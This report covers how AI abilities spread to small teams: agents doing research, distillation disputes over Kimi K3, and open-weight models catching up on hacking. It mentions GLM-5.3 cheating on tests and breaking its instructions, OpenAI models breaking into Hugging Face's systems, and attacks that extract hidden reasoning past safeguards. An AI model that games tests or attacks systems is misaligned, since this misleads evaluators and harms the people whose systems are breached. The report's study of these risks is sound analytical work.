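Unlike translation, research often has no clear target and no way to check the result. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model was built for.

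The agents ran on OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented chips for experiments and access to the web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper on the conference's scale of 1 to 6. One paper received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, with human help only for a bug in OpenClaw and some practical matters. Of the 11 collaborators the researchers had surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones.

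The agents then gave up on those ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that nothing worked. The agents' own automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in up to fifteen rounds of review. The agents responded mostly by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Both finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent.

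More experienced researchers would probably have recognised much earlier that they needed a new approach. If agents lack this kind of tacit knowledge, a small team can use them for engineering but can't yet get that knowledge from them.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. But when they repeated one of the tests with a different agent program (OpenAI's Codex) and model (GPT-5.6 Sol), they saw most of the same failures. That agent had the opposite problem with money, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

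The successful engineering may matter more than the rejections for the spread of know-how. A team that wants to reproduce a known result doesn't need an original idea, and it usually has a score to aim for. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which agents beat human experts at tasks of this kind, including speeding up the training of a model at GPT-2's level. They also report that agents have become far better over the past two years at reproducing published research. An agent that can repair rented machines by itself should also shorten jobs such as setting up a private copy of BLOOM, for which Rethink Priorities allowed three months in 2022. Agents may therefore help small teams catch up with frontier developers well before they can help them take the lead.

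### The model behind the tool

How much a small team gains from an agent program depends on the model the program connects to. In an early trial, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex couldn't use their OpenClaw setup effectively, so they switched to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote papers too poor to send to the reviewers when its step-by-step reasoning was turned off.

A company that sells access to a closed model can also withhold particular skills. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest model, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. A small team that paid for the same service would have faced the same limit, however good its agent program was.

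The team can switch to an open-weight model, as some Chinese developers have done by adapting OpenClaw to DeepSeek's model. But the agent is then limited to the abilities of the best model someone has chosen to release, and the team must find the computing power to run it.

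## Kimi K3 and the dispute over training on rivals' outputs

In July 2026, Beijing-based Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose programming ability set off a fall in American technology shares. The White House soon alleged that Moonshot had trained it partly on the outputs of Claude, Anthropic's closed model. If so, anyone who downloads K3 gets some of the abilities that Anthropic developed and chose not to release. Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, is common and not illegal in itself. The dispute is about companies that collect a rival's outputs in huge numbers, using false accounts and violating the rival's terms.

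### What Anthropic and the US government allege

Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop K3, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture.

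Anthropic had already made similar accusations in February, when its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which Anthropic published in September, gives much larger numbers and adds Alibaba, Z.ai and the electronics company Xiaomi. The daily averages below assume that the counts for Alibaba and Moonshot cover all of May, June and July.

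| Developer | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | — | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | — | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
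| Xiaomi | — | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | — | — | — |

These numbers don't measure how much training data each company gained. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its replies, keeping at least some of the exchanges for training. Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to work on its research software, which is an ordinary use of a model, though Anthropic doesn't allow it in China.

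Anthropic identified the companies from evidence such as internet addresses and account records, which outsiders can't check, and it competes with all of them. Its September account only partly supports Kratsios. The account describes campaigns against Anthropic's Opus models, and describes only Z.ai, which gave up, as targeting Fable. Moonshot may well have trained on Claude's outputs, but the account doesn't confirm that any of them came from Fable 5. Some of the 23 million exchanges may have come too late to affect K3, since the count runs to July, when K3 was released.

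OpenAI has a similar complaint. It says it broke up a campaign in July to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it attributes a core group of the accounts involved to people associated with Moonshot. It was unsure whether all the participants worked for the same organisation, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint advisory that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had been extracting abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies also called distillation the "critical core" of the companies'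 model development, as quoted in WHDH's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

### The replies

China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day that the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to a translation in the National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because American developers have distilled Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, as Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports.

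The ministry is right that American companies also train on rivals' outputs. Thinking Machines Lab used examples from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to fine-tune Inkling. The technique is the same, but the cases differ in whether the owner of the model that supplied the outputs agreed to it. Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, whereas Anthropic keeps Claude's private and forbids customers to train competing systems on its outputs without permission.

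Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, also defended distillation in August. He called it "an important principle of how the open source ecosystem works" and warned that restricting it would put the United States at a disadvantage, according to The Indian Express. Meta has an interest in the outcome because it has long released open-weight models and competes with the companies that want tighter rules.

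### How far the evidence goes

The practice is well documented. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an article that The Straits Times published in November as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described choosing about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with another OpenAI model, and using the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese.

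The researchers published these projects openly, and the Shanghai one looks more like s1 than like a covert campaign of 151 million exchanges. Reuters also found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but don't direct companies to distil American models. None of this shows how K3 got its abilities. According to The Indian Express, an August 2026 study found K3's answers strikingly close to those of US models on some prompts, but its researchers said this "cannot causally establish distillation".

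A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The best test would be to train K3 again without the disputed data and compare the results, but only Moonshot could do that.

### OpenAI's test of how cyber skill spreads

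In *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November, OpenAI describes a more limited experiment of this kind with its own models. It tested whether a student model that learns from a teacher's ordinary programming and defensive security work also becomes better at attacking computer systems.

Each training run started from the same pretrained student model. The baseline student learned from what a user normally sees: the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its tool use. The other student learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. OpenAI normally hides this text because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it valuable for training.

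After fine-tuning, students with the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning. After that, the student with the exact reasoning was ahead only when it could use the most computing OpenAI tested. With less computing, the baseline student did better, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

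OpenAI concluded that hiding the reasoning can limit how much cyber skill spreads, but the result after reinforcement learning weakens that claim. A developer that can afford to train its student model with reinforcement learning may lose little without the hidden reasoning, while a small team that can afford only fine-tuning probably loses more.

Because the baseline student was itself distilled, the comparison measures only what the hidden reasoning adds, not how much cyber skill a student gains from the visible answers. OpenAI also chose the models and tests, and it has a commercial interest in protecting its reasoning. Anthropic claims more broadly, based on its own research, that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected exchanges contain little about either.

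OpenAI says its defences have improved a great deal. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had generated for an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

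Even a very low success rate could matter at the scale Anthropic describes. If 0.2% of a million requests succeeded, the attacker would have 2,000 examples, twice as many as the s1 team trained on. OpenAI would probably close many of the accounts first, since it says it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts each week. The test also measures only the theft of hidden reasoning, and a customer can still save the visible answers, which the baseline student was trained on.

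### Why a copy still needs computing power

Distillation lets a developer skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning. In the kind DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a model has to write millions of answers, many of them wrong. A student model instead trains on good answers from a stronger model, whose owner has already paid for the chips used to find them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query, because a team can save the answer and train on it as often as it likes.

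But these answers are a small part of what a large model learns from. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 45 trillion in Inkling's main training run. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they would make up only about 3%. The developer must find the rest of the text elsewhere and pay to train on all of it. Otherwise it will have a weak base model, as in the Berkeley group's imitations of ChatGPT.

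Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who expects measures against distillation to affect mainly the later training that developers use to update existing models, and limits on computing to affect mainly the large first stage of training behind a new flagship model.

Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling any other company's models, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter about Chinese AI. One news outlet reported that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Another paraphrased him as saying that distillation only replicates what Claude can already do, so it could help a company keep closing the gap but would hardly let it get ahead.

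The timing supports him, because a company can collect a model's outputs only once the model exists, and must then train and release its own while the rival works on the next one. The newsletter estimates that Chinese equivalents usually appear about four to six months after new American models. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned in 2024 that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

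Zhang's argument applies best to a company that only copies. One that also makes its own discoveries could overtake the company it copies, and the newsletter credits Chinese laboratories with leading research on model efficiency. The argument is also about winning a race, which few small teams are trying to do. A team of five may be satisfied with abilities that were the best available six months ago.

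### Direct and indirect benefits for small teams

Small teams can distil a closed model directly without thousands of accounts, as the Alpaca and s1 groups did. But the resulting models have narrow abilities, and developers now hide closed models' reasoning, which makes those models less useful as teachers than when the s1 team copied Gemini's reasoning. An open-weight teacher avoids this second problem because its reasoning is visible.

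A campaign on Alibaba's scale takes much more work. Anthropic says Alibaba used thousands of accounts, and Alibaba had its own Qwen models to train on the results. A small team could collect some data in the same way but would struggle to train a large model with it. Small teams benefit when a larger company does the work and publishes the weights, as Moonshot did with K3.

Abilities may also pass through several models in this way. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and a month later Anthropic reported that it had found 3.4 million exchanges with Claude linked to the company. If some of these were used to train K2.5, Inkling learned partly from Claude indirectly, through K2.5. Nobody has shown that this happened, but it would be very hard to detect or prevent.

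So small teams probably gain single skills mostly from their own distillation, and broad ability mostly from models that larger companies release. Relying on released models has limits too. K3, for example, is far behind the leading US models on hacking tests, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The larger companies can also fall behind schedule, as two now seem to be doing.

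### Technical defences

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in July that technology could solve the problem (Semafor, *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*, 2026), even though his company had pressed the government to act. The research institute RAND disagreed six weeks later. Its *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that making distillation much more expensive, or the resulting models much worse, is unlikely on its own to remove the incentive to distil, and concludes that broader policy tools might be necessary.

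Later evidence partly supports both of them. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times). Another source said similar safeguards have slowed Moonshot. But Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta, where Zuckerberg had defended the practice three months earlier. This is what one would expect if RAND is right about incentives, because a developer that still wants the data will look for a less protected model to distill.

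Tighter defences also inconvenience honest customers. Helen Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, testified to the US Senate in April that companies must balance preventing misuse against keeping their products easy to access. The new identity checks may hinder a small team with a legitimate project more than they hinder Alibaba.

### Sanctions

The US government has threatened to go further. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the policy institute IAPS, recommends that the government consider both, along with minimum standards of defence for the AI industry.

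It isn't clear when distillation counts as theft. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubts that trade-secret law covers mass distillation, because a legitimate customer could have received the same kind of output. It accepts that the case would be different if distillers obtained full hidden reasoning, though it saw no evidence of this. Anthropic and OpenAI now say distillers have obtained some hidden reasoning, which may strengthen the trade-secret argument if they can prove it.

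Talks have produced little so far. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments, a US official told Reuters.

On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the Entity List, including a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. It cited a risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, and did not cite distillation. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary has ever diverted chips this way and plans to challenge the decision, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

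### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and distillation complicates the debate over whether the restrictions work. The think tank CNAS (2026) lists distillation as one of three ways for Chinese developers to make up for the chip shortage. The other two are spying on American companies and getting more computing power by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making them in China.

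Anthropic agrees that distillation undermines export controls, but thinks it also strengthens the case for them. In Anthropic's view, much of China's rapid progress depends on abilities taken from American models, though people may credit clever engineering and conclude that chips have become less important. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips. This is true of training the student model, but the teacher model's answers come from the American company's own chips. Anthropic has long supported export controls, and its argument depends on how much distillation contributed to Chinese progress, which remains in dispute.

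On 16 November the US government announced new limits on Chinese access to advanced chips. A rule that took effect three days later covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide these companies with more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips supply. Companies that already provided such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the government will decide case by case. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with some exceptions for American companies.

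The main training run of Ai2's Olmo 3 took about 47 days on up to 1,024 H100s, so it would take roughly 64 days on 750. Inkling's main run used ten times as many operations and would take about 21 months at the same speed. A Chinese start-up could therefore still train a respectable model below the limit, but a company like Moonshot would struggle to train a competitive flagship that way. Fine-tuning runs like s1's are far too small to be affected.

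Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its computing power and prefers foreign providers. It expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, and a source estimated that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

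These forecasts come from unnamed people. The rule is only weeks old, so it can hardly be the main reason Z.ai missed a November release date. Chinese developers may also find other chips, and some are already working with Huawei on systems for training. Chan expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but thinks the move to domestic chips could make China's developers less vulnerable to such restrictions later. Small teams can keep using the copies of K3 they have already downloaded, but they may have to wait longer for a better model.

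## Claude Mythos and the open-weight models that followed it in hacking ability

Until small teams get a better open-weight model, everyone else has time to prepare for what it will be able to do, including breaking into computers. In April 2026 Anthropic tried to use this time by giving selected defenders first access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find serious flaws in software and build working attacks on them with little human help. The eight months since then are the best available test of how long this time lasts and what people do with it.

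### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the programme, Project Glasswing, on 7 April. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) lists the twelve launch partners, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Anthropic itself. The partners could use Mythos for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations, promised up to $100 million in usage credits, and said it wouldn't make the model generally available. IBM joined in May, and about 150 more organisations followed on 2 June. Companies controlled from China or Russia couldn't take part, because Anthropic's terms already barred them from all its models.

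Anthropic didn't train Mythos specifically to hack. Its hacking ability came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which every large developer is working on, so rivals were likely to develop it too. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic limited the release to give defenders a head start before rivals caught up. The company expected many others to have similar models within six to twelve months, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*.

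The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, confirmed that Mythos was a large advance. Mythos solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises. A year earlier, no model could solve any of them. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

OpenAI released a rival model, GPT-5.5, in April, within weeks of Mythos. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes it as similar to Mythos at carrying out an attack, if slightly worse. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse dangerous requests and offered vetted users fuller access. AISI found a serious weakness in these safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly check the final version.

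Anthropic was therefore the only company with this ability for a very short time. But OpenAI still controlled access to GPT-5.5. The period that matters most for defenders ends when people can get the same ability without such controls, usually because someone has published the weights of a comparable model.

### How far behind open-weight models were in July

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the institute's first public estimate of this lag. AISI measured it to find out how much time defenders had to prepare. AISI says that releasing the weights of a model that is good at hacking creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

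AISI tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek. The first test had 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what compiled software does. Of these, 18 were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

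GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second test was the simulated company network that Mythos had completed. The network has about 20 machines in four sections. A successful attack requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, reaching about the same point as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

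AISI's overall estimate of the lag, four to seven months, combines the results of the two tests. In its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices. The comparison of cost per task includes only tasks that both models in the pair solved every time.

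| | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt on the network, 100 million tokens | GLM-5.2: $46; V4-Pro: $1.19 | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: about $85 |
| One narrow task | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | Opus 4.6: $15.17 |
| One narrow task | V4-Pro: $0.28 | Opus 4.5: $12.50 |

An attacker with $85 could therefore make one attempt with Opus or about 70 with V4-Pro. The extra attempts help a good deal if the model succeeds occasionally, but not if it always stalls at the same step.

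AISI considers the network result weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has fewer tests of this kind. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks hacking skill. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so real networks with good security would be harder to attack. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

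The estimate's biggest limitation is that it doesn't cover Mythos. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from November 2025 and February 2026, which came out before the large advance in April. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that advance.

### Later tests and why they disagree

The next evidence came from Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model together in July. They used the same simulated network and ExploitBench, a test based on 41 past flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a complete attack. The Decoder gives these results, with the American models' safeguards switched off:

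| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Complete attacks, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average steps on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. On average it completed slightly more steps than Opus 4.6, which AISI had measured at 16, but fewer than Mythos, at 22. It trailed Mythos by much more on ExploitBench, where Mosk reports a score of 57.2 for Mythos. Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model three months after Anthropic's announcement, but it was still weaker than Mythos on both tests. CAISI ranked it above GLM-5.2, until then the leading open-weight model for hacking.

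Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that GLM-5.3 leads the open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That would be January or February, before Mythos, so GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with Mythos on this index.

Open-weight models looked much stronger in two tests in November. Vals, a company that evaluates AI, built two simulated company networks. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, citing WIRED, reports that a restricted OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, achieved about 81% of the goals and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. Most of the difference came from the harder network, where the model had to break into one company to reach another. OpenAI's model achieved 27 of the 31 goals there and DeepSeek's 21. An attempt cost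 $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's.

In the other test, by the Israeli company A Security, two open-weight models matched or beat all five closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws the company had planted in web applications. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so seven percentage points equal one flaw. DeepSeek's model cost $0.81 per flaw found, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models, but these figures exclude part of the cost of a full scan.

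The results differ partly because the tests cover different skills. Finding a flaw is easier than building an attack that works, and completing a single attack is easier than planning a whole series. Open-weight models do best at finding flaws. The software company Semgrep, for example, tested models on one common type of flaw, in which a program fails to check whether a user may see a record. GLM-5.2 scored 39%, compared with 37% for the best Claude model tested. But Semgrep's chief technology officer, Drew Dennison, told SC Media before GLM-5.3 came out that Mythos was remarkable for turning suspected flaws into working attacks on a large scale, and that no open-weight model was close to that.

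The program around the model also affects results, as with other agents. Dennison said that giving a model a good agent program changed Semgrep's results more than switching models did. A Security ran every model in the same four-agent system, which directed the model to particular leads. This system probably helps weaker models more than stronger ones, because it does some of the planning for them.

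The choice of closed models also affects the comparison. A Security tested none of Anthropic's models, and the OpenAI model that Infosecurity Magazine names, GPT-5.6 Sol, was no longer the company's best by November. Vals did include a restricted model, but Alex Zenla of Edera, a security executive quoted by Mediafax, cautions that American laboratories may have stronger unreleased models.

A lag in months and a difference in scores can give opposite impressions. If closed models improve a lot in one month, open-weight models can be only a few months behind them and still score far lower. This happened in the summer, when AISI measured a shorter lag than in 2025 but Kimi K3 still scored less than half as high as the leading models on ExploitBench.

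### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. The company wanted time to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai worked with vetted security partners during the delay and then released the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and alter them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, contrasts this temporary restriction with the policy of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking.

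Two weeks is far shorter than the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2 in full. It is long enough to find some faults in a model's safeguards, and perhaps for a few partners to scan their most important code, but much too short for other companies to fix the flaws found in such a scan and get the fixes to users.

Outside assessments broadly confirmed that GLM-5.3 was dangerous. CAISI judged in September that it was the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the company Irregular found the model could succeed at multi-stage attacks but broke its instructions in some tests. Such cheating can make a model's score overstate its skill.

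On 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that the models Anthropic had tried to prepare for "have now arrived". They said GLM-5.3, like Mythos, could build complete attacks by itself, and that its safeguards usually failed in Anthropic's tests, while Claude's held. They concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious users could do, but accepted that it could also help defenders.

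Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has accused it of misusing Claude, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but CAISI's separate assessment supports at least part of it. If GLM-5.3 did match Mythos, an equivalent open-weight model was released a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement, slightly sooner than the earliest Anthropic had expected. If Epoch AI's index is a better guide, no open-weight model had matched the full ability of Mythos by late August, but attackers already had much of what they needed.

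### What the Glasswing firms did with the time

Mosk's study is the most careful test of whether the selected firms used their head start. It counts how many flaws in each firm's products became public each month, using the international list that numbers every disclosed flaw. The main comparison is between 13 firms in the programme (the launch partners and IBM) and 267 Chinese firms, from October 2025 to September 2026.

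The two groups are very different in size. Before the launch, the Glasswing firms disclosed about 29 flaws each per month and the Chinese firms fewer than one. The study therefore compares the growth within each group:

ln(1 + N) = firm + month + β × access.

N is a firm's number of disclosed flaws in a month. The firm term accounts for permanent differences between firms, such as size, and the month term accounts for changes that affect every firm. β is the extra growth at firms with access to Mythos. Mosk estimates it at 0.784, and since e^0.784 is about 2.19, disclosures rose by about 120% more than at the Chinese firms, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Repeating the analysis with the programme's start date moved a year earlier showed no effect, which suggests that the result isn't just the continuation of an older trend.

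The additional flaws weren't trivial, since disclosures of the more damaging kinds rose about two and a half times. The number of flaws that the firms' own security teams were credited with finding rose from about 4 per firm each month to 32, as one would expect if Mythos was doing much of the searching.

Mosk gets a weaker result from a comparison with 26 large firms outside China, including other security companies, chip makers and banks. β is 0.339, an increase of about 40%, with a standard error of 0.199. The ordinary 95% range therefore runs from a 5% fall to slightly more than a doubling, although another test that Mosk uses for small groups of firms gives stronger support for an effect.

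The estimate is smaller partly because this comparison covers only the first two months after the launch. It stops in May because some of the 26 firms may have joined the programme in June. When Mosk compared the Glasswing firms with Chinese ones, the effect was also smaller in those two months than later. The 26 firms could also buy other strong American models, whereas Chinese firms couldn't legitimately use any of Anthropic's. And some of the 26 may have been among the 40 or more unnamed organisations that had Mythos from the start, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. The true effect of Mythos in the first two months may well have been closer to 40% than to 120%.

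Mosk finds no sign that the Glasswing firms became slower at repairing flaws that outsiders had reported, but this covers only flaws the firms had already fixed and disclosed. Anthropic said that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them not yet public. The 13 firms' additional disclosures come to about 470 a month, and at that rate it would take 21 months to publish 10,000. The comparison is rough because other organisations found some of those flaws and will publish some of them. Even so, it suggests that the firms found flaws much faster than they could deal with them, and that five months was too short to clear the backlog.

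The effect on attacks is less clear. Before the launch, attackers were known to have exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. This share fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, because the Glasswing firms disclosed many more flaws that attackers weren't using. But the number of flaws exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month, with no change relative to the large firms outside China. Mosk sees no evidence that publishing the additional flaws helped attackers or, so far, that finding them prevented attacks. The numbers are too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction, and they mostly cover the months before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

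### Fixes that users haven't installed

Mosk also couldn't observe whether users had installed the fixes. This has become more important, because a published fix shows an attacker where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe experiments in which GLM-5.3 exploited the delay between when a fix for a popular web browser was published and when it reached users, at a computing cost of about $1,000.

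This is well within a small team's budget, and it makes it less clear when a preparation window ends. Even if defenders find a flaw first and repair it properly, they can still put users at risk if the repair takes weeks to reach them. Fixing more flaws creates more of these opportunities for attackers. Defenders can reduce the danger by delivering each fix as soon as they publish it, but many organisations delay updates for reasons such as checking that nothing else stops working.

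### Defenders outside the programme

Project Glasswing began mostly with very large American companies, but others may have benefited indirectly. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to Mythos and had to compete with it when they searched the Glasswing firms' code. Mosk estimates that a researcher who had worked only on that code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Part of the 57% drop may continue an earlier decline. If the pattern is real, though, firms without access got more help from human researchers because Mythos had taken over some of the researchers' usual work.

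Open-weight models helped defenders more directly. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) recounts how closed models from OpenAI, including GPT-5.6 Sol, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another American company, in July. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone could download, in its defence. Only weeks earlier, AISI and others had begun to worry about how attackers might use GLM-5.2.

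A defender has good reasons to choose an open-weight model. The defender can run the model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send details of an attack to another company, and the developer can't change or withdraw the model partway through the work. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that has stopped one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article thinks he overstates this, because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

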